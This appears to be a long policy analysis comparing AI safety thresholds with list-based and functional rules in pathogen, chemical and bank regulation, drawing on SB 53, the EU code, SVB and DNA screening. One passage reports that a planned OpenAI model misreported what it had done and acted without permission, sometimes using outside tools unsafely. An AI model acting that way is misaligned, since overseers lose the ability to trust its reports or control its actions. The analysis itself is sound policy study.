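Karnofsky replies that legislators have shown almost no willingness to slow AI deliberately, so the effort would probably have achieved little. He also says that California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for AI developers have much in common with company safety policies. The critic cites the EU's law as support for the opposing view, because it imposes duties on leading developers as soon as it takes effect.

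Both have a point. The laws use training compute mainly to set their scope, and then require developers to do much of what company policies had already established, such as testing models and publishing safety frameworks. But Karnofsky himself says that legislators have not come close to requiring a pause under certain conditions. Pausing, the most demanding part of the if-then idea, is therefore still voluntary.

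Companies also keep their legal documents separate from their more ambitious policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the EU's AI Act, while its *Preparedness Framework* can go beyond legal requirements. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate compliance framework too. The separation lets a company promise more than the law requires, but it may make the extra promises harder to enforce.

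Liability would change the incentive without requiring anyone to locate a threshold. If the company had to bear half of the harm from a miss instead of a tenth, the probability of danger at which it would pause would fall from 50 percent to about 17 percent. However, no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost far more than the company was worth, so liability would work better for moderate harms. Limits on data centres would avoid the measurement problem, but they would impose costs whether or not danger was near, which if-then commitments were meant to avoid.

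The choice depends partly on whether every leading company would prefer a joint slowdown to a race. If they all would, a promise to stop if the others stop could help. Karnofsky doubts it, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If so, voluntary promises are not enough, and governments would have to impose the rule.

*OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined other industry leaders in September 2026 in calling for slower AI development. OpenAI has also said it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. These statements are not binding, but they make it harder for either company to argue that a joint rule is unachievable. Williams and Freund had already argued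 that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for regulation.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled a major release after its own tests went badly. GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned successor to Astra, was due out in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

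Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave these two problems as the reasons for the decision. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it would not release the model. Neither reason involves a capability threshold. Astra had already reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in OpenAI's framework, so a more capable successor had no further cyber threshold to cross. OpenAI seems to have based the decision on a general standard for how a model must behave before release.

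This standard was easier to apply than most capability thresholds. OpenAI could compare the new model with its predecessor and see that it was worse, without knowing when deception becomes catastrophic. The comparison would be less useful if the predecessor had also been unsafe. Outsiders also still depend on OpenAI to decide what is good enough.

The case is evidence against the view that a company will always interpret its tests in its own favour. OpenAI gave up a launch that was days or weeks away. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning in August while it strengthened safeguards. But both sacrifices were limited. After cancelling the release, OpenAI carried on with future models that it expected to be even more capable. The company's commercial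 interests also partly favoured the cancellation, because customers have little use for an agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions.

A threshold for dangerous help with weapons usually lacks commercial support, because most customers would never notice the danger. A model that faithfully helped a user carry out an attack could also pass a release standard based on honesty and obedience.

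## Lists and functions in biological and chemical regulation

For decades, regulators of pathogens and chemicals have been choosing between specific lines and general standards like the one that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

A *list* names the agents or substances that a rule covers. A *functional rule* covers anything that has a given effect, or that someone holds for a given purpose. A rule that requires a licence to keep the smallpox virus relies on a list, while a ban on making any virus more contagious is functional.

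Lists are clear and easy to apply. A laboratory manager can compare the contents of a freezer with a list, and an inspector who does the same should get the same answer. But regulators can't list an agent they don't know about. A functional rule covers a new agent as soon as someone makes it, but people have to judge whether the work has the forbidden effect, and competent people will sometimes disagree.

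Suppose that 10 of 1,000 research projects are dangerous. A list covers 50 of them, 6 dangerous and 44 harmless. Under a functional rule, reviewers judge each of the 1,000 projects correctly 90 percent of the time, so they catch 9 dangerous projects and wrongly flag 99 harmless ones. The functional rule therefore catches 3 more dangerous projects than the list and raises 55 more false alarms. Leaving aside the extra work of reviewing every project, the functional rule is better only if missing a dangerous project is more than about 18 times as bad as a false alarm (55 ÷ 3).

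### Pathogens and research

The US Federal Select Agent Program controls the possession of roughly 60 listed pathogens and toxins, including the agents that cause Ebola, plague and anthrax. A laboratory that holds one must register, let the FBI vet its staff and accept inspections. Officials review the list at least every two years, but additions can be slow. The SARS virus emerged in late 2002, and officials added it to the list in 2012.

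Controlling existing samples also became a less complete safeguard as scientists learned to build viruses from scratch. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces efforts to prevent misuse of gene synthesis back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically.

Regulators who know who holds a virus still have to decide which experiments on it are too risky. In 2012, after two teams had made bird flu spread between ferrets, the US government introduced a policy for federally funded research. A project needed extra oversight if it involved one of 15 named agents and was likely to have one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment. An experiment that made a coronavirus more contagious fell outside the policy because no coronavirus was among the 15 agents.

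A broader policy followed in 2024, with a longer list of agents and a separate functional category for any pathogen that research might make capable of causing a pandemic. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5, President Trump signed the order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which called the previous administration's oversight insufficient and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026, almost eleven months late.

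| Policy | Agents covered | Effects covered | Result for a covered project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 named agents | Seven | Extra review and a plan to reduce the risks |
| 2024 | A longer list, plus any pathogen that research might give pandemic potential | Nine for listed agents | Extra review, strictest for potential pandemic pathogens |
| 2026 | Any biological agent | Seven, if the consequences for society could be serious | No federal funding, with independent review of possible cases |

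The seven effects in the 2026 policy are nearly the same as those from 2012. The government kept its list of worrying effects but dropped its list of agents, and the policy describes the change as a "shift from the previous list-based approach".

Applying the new policy takes judgement at almost every step. Scientists must state in writing whether their work might produce one of the seven effects. An effect counts if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they think it is technically possible yet highly unlikely. Reviewers must also weigh any contribution to medicines or vaccines against the possible harm. Possible cases go to a single independent board, which should normally make a recommendation within 90 days.

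Even some supporters of stricter rules are uneasy about this. In Reardon's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch says officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". The microbiologists' society ASM objected that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. There is already some evidence of overreach. Huxiu's Chinese-language article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended for now. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

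The penalties may add to scientists' caution. A scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the board may audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their projects are harmless. AI developers under voluntary policies have the opposite incentive, because finding danger costs them money. However, a scientist who expects the board to reject a project still has a reason to describe it as harmless.

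Lists remain under the 2026 policy. The select agent rules are still in force, and the government must publish a list of foreign entities that researchers may not work with. NIH, the main American funder of medical research, is making a similar change to its biosafety rules, which for nearly 50 years have covered work using a particular technique, recombinant DNA. A draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules to all biohazards, but laboratories could still consult a published classification of agents by risk.

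### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make custom DNA screen their customers' orders. Their software mostly compares each order with known sequences from controlled pathogens and toxins, so it works like a list that also catches close matches.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether biosecurity screening software would recognise harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. They generated about 76,000 variants of 72 proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The software flagged nearly all the originals but missed many of the variants. Ticong (2025) reports in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* that one tool flagged only about 23 percent of them.

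The researchers then worked with the software's suppliers to fix the tools, which afterward caught an average of 72 percent of all the variants. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper, reports an average of 97 percent for the variants judged most likely to still work. The 23 percent figure is for a single tool, so comparing it with these averages would exaggerate the improvement.

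Missing a variant that does not work does little harm, so the 97 percent figure is more important. But it depends on computer predictions of which variants would work, and nobody made the proteins to check. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told Michigan Public (*AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, 2025) that such a check would be valuable, but that treaties against biological weapons might prohibit it. Developers face much the same problem with the AI biological weapons threshold. Natalio Krasnogor, a computer scientist who also works in synthetic biology, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes* that turning a design into a useful quantity of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money.

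The fix made the list better at catching disguised versions of known proteins. *Beyond sequence similarity*, a 2026 proposal, calls for software that predicts what a protein would do, even if it resembles nothing on a list. The proposal would start with toxins, the easiest case. Its main argument is that physics and biochemistry greatly restrict which proteins can work, so software could learn to recognise dangerous functions.

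False alarms could be a serious problem for such software. Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier, told Michigan Public that it had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years. If a company received 100,000 legitimate orders a year and its software wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, staff would have to investigate 1,000 orders, probably without finding an attacker. Screening by function therefore has to be very accurate before companies can use it for every order. Until then, they could use it as a second check on orders that already look unusual.

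An American policy issued on November 5, 2026 mostly improves the list. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that NIST, a federal standards agency, will maintain the list of worrying sequences and the method for identifying them, and will also try to get past suppliers' defences. Suppliers will have to screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA) and verify their customers. Verifying customers does a little of what a functional rule does, because a customer's identity can be a clue to the order's purpose.

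The policy's main weakness is that it binds only buyers with federal life sciences funding. A privately funded buyer can still use a supplier that does not screen, and even a perfect list would not prevent that. The policy also does not take full effect until October 2027. NTI wants Congress to cover every supplier. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that American requirements could then spread abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the United States.

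### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and now has 193 member countries, uses both lists and a functional definition. The functional definition, called the *general purpose criterion*, treats any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

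The convention also has three lists, called schedules, that determine much of what countries must declare and what inspectors check:

| Schedule | Kind of chemical | Main routine control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin | A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, for a few permitted purposes |
| 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses | Countries declare plants above yearly limits of 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
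| 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene | Countries declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year |

A chemical can be a weapon without being on any schedule. Chlorine is unscheduled, and cities use it to treat drinking water. Inspectors could not track every tonne of it, but investigators found that Syrian government forces had dropped it on civilians, which was clearly a use of chemical weapons.

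In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. Both survived, but a local woman later died after handling the poison. The Novichoks were not on the schedules, although a Russian chemist had revealed their existence in the 1990s. The attack was still illegal under the general purpose criterion. In November 2019 the member countries agreed to add the Novichoks to Schedule 1, their first change to the schedules, and the addition took effect in June 2020. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a similar agent that was not on the updated list.

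The functional rule made both poisonings illegal but did not prevent them. Listing an agent has practical effects that a general ban lacks. Countries have to declare any stocks and laboratories, inspectors can check them, and exporters know what they may not ship.

AI could make it harder to keep the schedules complete. In an experiment described by Michigan Public, an AI tool took less than six hours to propose 40,000 molecules with properties like those of nerve agents. Some were known weapons, and others were unknown molecules that the tool predicted would be more toxic. The researchers made none of them, and many might not work. No committee could list candidates at that speed, but the general purpose criterion would cover any made for use as a weapon.

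The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows what can happen when a treaty has only a functional rule. It bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has neither a list of agents nor routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran a very large weapons programme. The lack of inspections probably mattered more than the lack of a list, but inspectors need some way to decide where to go, and a list provides one.

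### Chemicals by the tonne, and PFAS

Most chemicals are not weapons, and the European Union decides how much it needs to know about them partly by weight. Under its main chemicals law, REACH, a company must register a substance if it makes or imports at least one tonne a year. The information it must provide increases with the amount:

| Tonnes a year | Information required |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Basic properties and limited data on toxicity |
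| 10 to 100 | More toxicity data and a chemical safety assessment |
| 100 to 1,000 | Longer studies, or proposals to carry them out |
| 1,000 or more | The fullest set of long-term studies |

Tonnage roughly indicates how much of a substance people and wildlife will encounter, but not how toxic it is. The EU partly corrected for this when it phased the law in. Companies had until 2010 to register existing substances they handled in amounts of 1,000 tonnes or more, and until 2018 for the smallest amounts. But for substances already known to cause cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm, the 2010 deadline applied from one tonne.

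The tonnage bands apply to each company separately. Twenty companies could each import 900 kilograms of a substance, 18 tonnes in total, without registering any of it. The bands mainly determine what companies must find out about a substance, and the EU can still restrict a dangerous one at any tonnage.

PFAS, a family of more than 10,000 synthetic chemicals, have caused a long dispute over whether to regulate substances one by one or as a class. Manufacturers use them in products from non-stick pans to computer chips. PFAS or their breakdown products last so long in the environment that people often call them "forever chemicals".

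Countries have mostly restricted PFAS one at a time or in small groups. Parties to an international treaty on persistent pollutants added PFOS to its list in 2009, PFOA in 2019 and PFHxS in 2022. At that pace, restricting all PFAS would take more than 400 years, even if each decision covered a hundred related chemicals. Manufacturers also replaced restricted PFAS with closely related ones. The EU later identified one replacement for PFOA, GenX, as a substance of very high concern.

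In January 2023 Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed restricting PFAS across the EU as a class, defined by chemical structure. Their main argument was persistence. If almost all PFAS build up in the environment, regulators who wait for proof of harm from each one will act only after the pollution has become nearly impossible to remove. A class rule also stops companies from switching to a similar chemical that isn't listed.

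Manufacturers reply that the family is too varied for one rule. Some PFAS are solid plastics that the body hardly absorbs, and some have no good substitute in medical devices or chip-making. The five countries accepted part of this objection. Under their original proposal, most uses would end after 18 months, and certain listed uses would have another 5 or 12 years. This reverses the usual arrangement, because the rule covers everything and the list contains the exceptions. A company that wants an exception has to justify it, so gaps in knowledge delay the company instead of the regulator.

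### How far the comparison reaches AI

Many working regimes use a list for routine enforcement and a functional rule as a backstop. Customs officers and inspectors can apply the list without arguing about intentions. The functional rule covers new substances and attempts to get around the list, but it has little effect unless someone has the authority and information to apply it.

Training compute, like tonnage, is a crude proxy that is most useful for deciding when to require more information. Capability thresholds are closer to functional rules, because words like "significantly" require judgement, as "serious consequences" does in the American research policy. The EU comes close to combining the two designs because it can also designate AI models below the compute threshold, while California's SB 53 has no such provision.

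The comparison is weakest on identity. A sample of a listed virus will be the same agent next month, and any competent laboratory can confirm what it is. A virus can mutate and a chemist can alter a molecule, but in both cases the agent itself changes. A model can become more dangerous with no change to its weights, as people find better ways to use it. A regulator could list dangerous models by name, but a user who trained an open model further would have an unlisted version with much the same abilities. Redesigned proteins pose the same problem for DNA screening, and catching such copies of a model would again require testing what they can do.

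The general purpose criterion is also hard to apply to AI. It works partly because quantity is evidence of purpose. A few grams of a nerve agent might be for testing gas masks, but a hundred tonnes could not be. There is no comparable evidence for a general-purpose AI model, since its developer nearly always has a legitimate purpose and students and criminals use the same copy. A rule based on purpose could therefore cover people who misuse a model, or a developer who trained one specifically to design weapons, but it would do little to regulate an ordinary developer whose product happened to be dangerous.

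Lists also tend to grow after something has gone wrong, as the schedules did after Salisbury. That may be tolerable when the first incident harms a few people, but much less so if the first one could be a catastrophe.

Despite these problems, regulators can still use lists by applying them to the physical things that a dangerous model would help someone obtain. The 2026 research policy takes a similar approach. It bans purely computational design of biological agents only when a foreign entity of concern is involved, but it applies once a researcher proposes to make what the computer designed. Screening DNA orders likewise protects against harmful advice from any model, without anyone having to decide which models are dangerous. This approach works only for hazards that depend on materials someone can control, so it would not help against a cyberattack.

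## Size lines and capital triggers in financial regulation

Bank regulators rely mostly on numerical thresholds rather than a list of specific hazards, because almost any bank can threaten others if it grows large and manages its money badly. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* describes American rules that become stricter at $500 million in assets, again at $1 billion, and at many points above that.

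The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, created one of the most important size lines. It required the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, to set stricter standards for banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards covered capital, cash reserves, plans for the bank's own failure, and *stress tests*, which estimate how a bank would fare in a severe downturn. In 2018 Congress raised the general line to $250 billion but let the Fed apply the standards to groups with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed did so in 2019, with lighter requirements for most banks near the bottom of that range.

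Size is a reasonable guide to how much damage a bank's failure would do, but a poor guide to how likely the failure is.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which mainly served technology companies and their investors, had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, its parent company announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. Managers expected another $100 billion in withdrawals the day after, but California's regulator closed the bank first.

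The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's own review blames SVB's directors and managers first, but it also criticises the new thresholds. In 2018 the Fed had raised the size threshold for a larger supervisory team and closer scrutiny from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that scrutiny of SVB by at least three years.

SVB's average assets passed $100 billion in June 2021, 21 months before it failed. That could have been enough warning, but the stricter rules came with long transition periods. Such periods suit a bank that grows slowly, and SVB had tripled in size in two years. The Federal Reserve compared the rules SVB faced with those it would have faced without the changes:

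| Requirement | Under the rules in force | Under the older rules |
|---|---|---|
| First stress test by the Fed | 2024 | 2020 |
| Enough liquid assets for a 30-day crisis | A reduced requirement, due in late 2023, which SVB would have met | The full requirement, which SVB would have missed by about $8 billion in December 2022 |
| Main capital ratio, end of 2022 | 12.1% | 10.4%, because some losses on bonds would have counted |

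Under the old rules, the full liquidity requirement would have applied to SVB because the bank had more than $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB never reached the separate size threshold of $250 billion. The Fed acknowledges that SVB might have kept its foreign exposure down to avoid the requirement.

The older rules probably would not have saved SVB. Under those rules, its liquidity shortfall by February 2023 would have been about $14 billion, a tenth of the $140 billion that depositors had withdrawn or were about to withdraw. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* concedes that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made SVB more resilient. Earlier stress tests might also have missed the problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*, the severe scenario for 2022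 assumed that interest rates on government bonds would fall. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* disputes that the 2018 changes were to blame and points instead to inflation and the Fed's own rate rises.

The evidence against the supervisors is stronger, because they had seen many of the problems. The Federal Reserve had issued 54 formal findings to SVB since 2019, and 31 were still open when the bank failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. Examiners noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed interest rate risk in 2020 and 2021 but issued no formal finding until November 2022. Supervisors spent more than seven months drafting an agreement on wider management failings, and the bank collapsed before they delivered it.

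The thresholds contributed to this hesitation. Supervisors did not want to appear to be applying large-bank standards to a smaller bank, so they were reluctant to act on banks below the line. When SVB crossed it, the new supervisory team inherited good ratings from the old one and found them hard to lower. Staff also told the Fed's reviewers that they had felt pressure to collect more evidence before criticising a bank.

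SVB also had internal triggers, and it responded to some breaches by changing how it measured risk. It had exceeded its own limit on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it changed its assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits, which removed the reported breach but didn't make its bonds any less risky. After it failed its own liquidity tests later that year, it switched to less conservative assumptions for those tests too.

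### Staying just below the line

A bank can stay below a size line by growing more slowly. Dodd-Frank imposed annual stress tests and a cap on some debit card fees at $10 billion in assets. Liberty Street Economics (2016), a New York Fed blog, found that banks had begun to bunch just below that line. Among observations of banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets, the share below $10 billion rose from 48 percent before the law to 77 percent after it, according to figures in The MReport. The researchers found no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just under the law's lines also expanded their lending more slowly.

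The growth that banks give up to stay below a size threshold indicates how costly they find the rules. *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) used this to estimate a cost of 0.41 percent of annual profit at the $10 billion threshold. Columbia Business School reports 0.52 percent at $50 billion from the same research. For a bank earning $100 million a year, 0.41 percent is only $410,000, so even a fairly cheap duty can change behaviour near a threshold. The research found no bunching before Dodd-Frank, or at round numbers with no legal meaning, such as $20 billion. After the thresholds moved, bunching below $50 billion declined, and some banks began to bunch below $100 billion and $250 billion.

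AI developers may find it easier than banks to avoid a threshold, because they choose their training compute in advance, while a bank's size depends partly on how much its customers deposit. A developer that stops just below a compute threshold can also recover much of the lost ability through distillation or longer reasoning, whereas a bank that stops at $9.9 billion remains smaller.

Fixed thresholds also go out of date, and dollar and compute thresholds do so in opposite directions. Inflation and economic growth push more banks over a dollar threshold, so banks press regulators to raise it. In January 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, suggested linking the thresholds to the size of the economy, which would raise them by 41.8 percent, from $100 billion to about $142 billion for example, according to *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*.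 EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that the Fed is now considering adjustments every five years. That would be far too slow for compute thresholds, which would need to be lowered, since better algorithms could cut the compute a capability needs about a hundredfold in that time.

### Prompt corrective action

American law uses a different set of lines to detect banks in trouble. They date from 1991, when GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress, reported in *Bank Supervision* that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases. GAO proposed a "tripwire system" that would force them to act, and Congress adopted a version later that year, called *prompt corrective action*.

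The tripwires measure capital, which is what a bank's owners would have left if it sold its assets and paid its debts. Regulators use several ratios. The simplest compares capital with total assets:

| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
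| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Stronger measures, such as replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a slightly different measure | Regulators normally take over the bank within 90 days |

A bank with $100 billion in assets and $5 billion in capital starts in the top category. If it loses $3.1 billion, it has $1.9 billion in capital and $96.9 billion in assets. Its ratio is then just under 2 percent, which puts it in the bottom category. When losses come quickly, regulators may have little time to act at the stages in between.

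GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) examined the system of capital triggers after more than 300 banks had failed in the financial crisis and cost the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. It found that capital lags behind other signs of trouble. A bank may first make bad loans, then earn less as borrowers fall behind, and lose capital only when it recognises the losses. GAO had noted in 1991 that capital problems mostly began with a bank's assets, earnings or management. The 2011 report urged regulators to consider triggers that would respond earlier to such problems.

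A review by the Federal Reserve OIG (2011) and other inspectors general concluded that regulators had applied the capital triggers appropriately, but that the reliance on capital and the speed of the downturn had limited what the rules could achieve.

SVB shows the lag even more clearly. Its capital stayed above the required minimums and buffers from 2017 to 2022, so it never hit these triggers. The official ratio left out about $15 billion in losses on bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity. Those losses exceeded the $13.7 billion of capital in its main ratio, and they mattered once depositors wanted their money back.

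Earlier indicators can mislead too. One common measure of a bank's funding, the ratio of "core" deposits to assets, made SVB look stable because it counted the large uninsured deposits that customers later withdrew. Regulators who set an early trigger therefore need a good understanding of how a bank might fail.

### Companies or activities

Dodd-Frank also covers large financial companies that are not banks. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury secretary, can place such a company under the Fed's supervision if its failure or activities could threaten the financial system. Venable's *Tinker, Tailor, Banker, FSOC Designation* (2023) counts four companies that the council has designated. None is still under that supervision.

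The alternative is to regulate risky activities, whoever carries them out. Suppose fifty funds each put $20 billion into the same fragile investment. None may be large enough to designate, but together they have a trillion dollars at risk. A rule for the activity would cover them all. It would also avoid a problem that Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) mention in their history of the policy, that a designated company bears costs that rivals offering the same products do not. But a rule for one activity can miss a company whose activities are dangerous in combination.

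American policy has moved back and forth between the two. In 2019 the council decided to address activities first and designate a company only if that was not enough, after weighing costs against benefits and considering how likely the company was to get into trouble. It dropped all three requirements in 2023. In March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose a return to addressing activities first, according to the U.S. Treasury. It was still working on the final text in July, according to the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Public Citizen objects in its *Comment to FSOC* (2026) that the proposal would make risky companies harder to designate.

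The dispute over likelihood resembles the dispute over capability and risk thresholds in AI. Under the 2023 approach, regulators assume that a company gets into trouble and assess how much damage would follow, while the 2019 approach also requires them to estimate how likely the trouble is. That estimate could prevent needless designations, but it gives a company one more uncertain number to contest.

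The changes in wording had little visible effect on designations. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a council of inspectors general, found that the oversight council selected no company between December 2019 and July 2024. Its designations committee never met in that time, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The oversight council said this was because the committee had no company to consider. The auditors noted that other committees were watching for threats, and that member agencies thought the oversight council could still do its job. The European Commission's power to designate AI models below the compute threshold could also go unused.

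### Scoring the largest banks

Regulators use a score instead of a single size line for the world's most important banks. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores them on size, complexity, cross-border activity, links to other financial firms, and how hard their services would be to replace. In each category, a bank's score is roughly its share of the total for the world's largest banks. The overall score is the average of the five, so a bank with shares of 4, 3, 2, 2 and 3 percent scores 2.8 percent, or 280 points.

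| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 130 to 229 | 1% |
| 230 to 329 | 1.5% |
| 330 to 429 | 2% |
| 430 to 529 | 2.5% |
| 530 to 629 | 3.5% |

The steps still give banks a reason to stay below each line. A bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are) must hold another $5 billion in capital if it goes from 329 to 330 points. It can gain a lot by shrinking briefly around the date regulators take the measurement. A Fed proposal in the Federal Register (2026) would use averages for some measures now taken on a single day and make the surcharge rise more smoothly. With steps of a tenth of a percentage point, for instance, the same one-point increase would require only $1 billion more.

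A bank's score also depends on how regulators calculate it. The Basel method measures each bank's share of the total, so if every large bank doubled its risk, no bank's score would change. The United States adds a second method, which uses fixed weights and counts reliance on short-term funding. It then applies whichever result is higher. Walker (2026) reports in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that six American banks now face higher surcharges under US rules than under the Basel method.

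### What carries over to AI

AI capability tests are better than capital ratios in one respect, because they can detect a dangerous ability before anyone has used it. Measures of the pace of AI research have a lag much closer to that of capital ratios.

Graded duties would help most where measurements are imprecise. If a developer's monitoring and outside review increased steadily with its estimated research speed-up, it would hardly matter whether the estimate was 1.97 or 2. Not every response can be graded, since a company either releases a model's weights or keeps them. But the company could do much of the preparation in steps, so that fewer decisions would depend on a single disputed measurement.

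Designing a role for supervisors' judgement is harder. GAO wanted tripwires because regulators with discretion had acted too weakly, yet at SVB the capital tripwires gave no warning and only the supervisors' judgement could have helped. A rule could combine the two by attaching the trigger to the supervisors' own findings. If a developer left a serious weakness unfixed for six months, for example, the regulator would have to impose restrictions or explain publicly why it had not. Supervisors would still decide which weaknesses were serious, but they could not keep collecting evidence indefinitely.

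They would also need enough people and the freedom to raise concerns early. SVB's supervision was inadequate even with a team of about 20 in the bank's last two years, and METR's study of Anthropic had the equivalent of only 2.5 full-time people. American policy is now moving towards less discretion for bank examiners. Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that two bank regulators told examiners in August to focus on material financial risks. That focus might have helped at SVB, where interest rate risk was one of dozens of problems. But weak management was an early sign of trouble there, and examiners may wait longer to object if they have to connect such weaknesses to a financial risk.

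Bank regulators also have decades of failures to calibrate against. GAO could compare capital ratios with outcomes at hundreds of banks, and regulators still missed SVB. AI regulators have no comparable record of catastrophes, and for the worst hazards it would be unacceptable to wait for one to accumulate. They will have to learn mostly from near misses such as the Hugging Face incident, so full reporting of those incidents is much more valuable.

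## Oversight that applies without a trigger

A developer can report near misses, publish its safety plans, summarise its risks every few months, protect employees who raise concerns and let outsiders examine its work without anyone first agreeing that its models are dangerous. Standing duties like these apply however capable a model is, so the developer has less to gain from arguing that the model is below a threshold.

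California's SB 53 relies mostly on duties of this kind. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later rules. This order makes sense when people disagree about where danger begins, but it works only if the evidence is good and someone uses it in time.

### Who reports what, and to whom

The main legal duties come from SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice, which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic's policy and a September 2026 White House accord add voluntary commitments.

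| Source | What the developer provides | Who receives it | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework | The public | Yearly review; changes within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Same |
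| SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents | The same office, or an authority such as the police if lives are in imminent danger | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | A safety framework and incident reports | The public and a new state office | Incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU code | A framework, a risk report on each model, and incident reports | The Commission's AI Office | Model reports by release, then at least every six months for most leading models; incidents within 2 to 15 days | None under the code itself, but fines under the AI Act |
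| Anthropic's policy | Risk Reports | The public, with redactions | Every three to six months | None |
| White House accord | Findings about safety controls | A committee of the company's board | Not specified | None |

California's SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They include how the developer sets capability thresholds, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risk that a model in internal use will get around human oversight. The developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially misleading statements about doing so.

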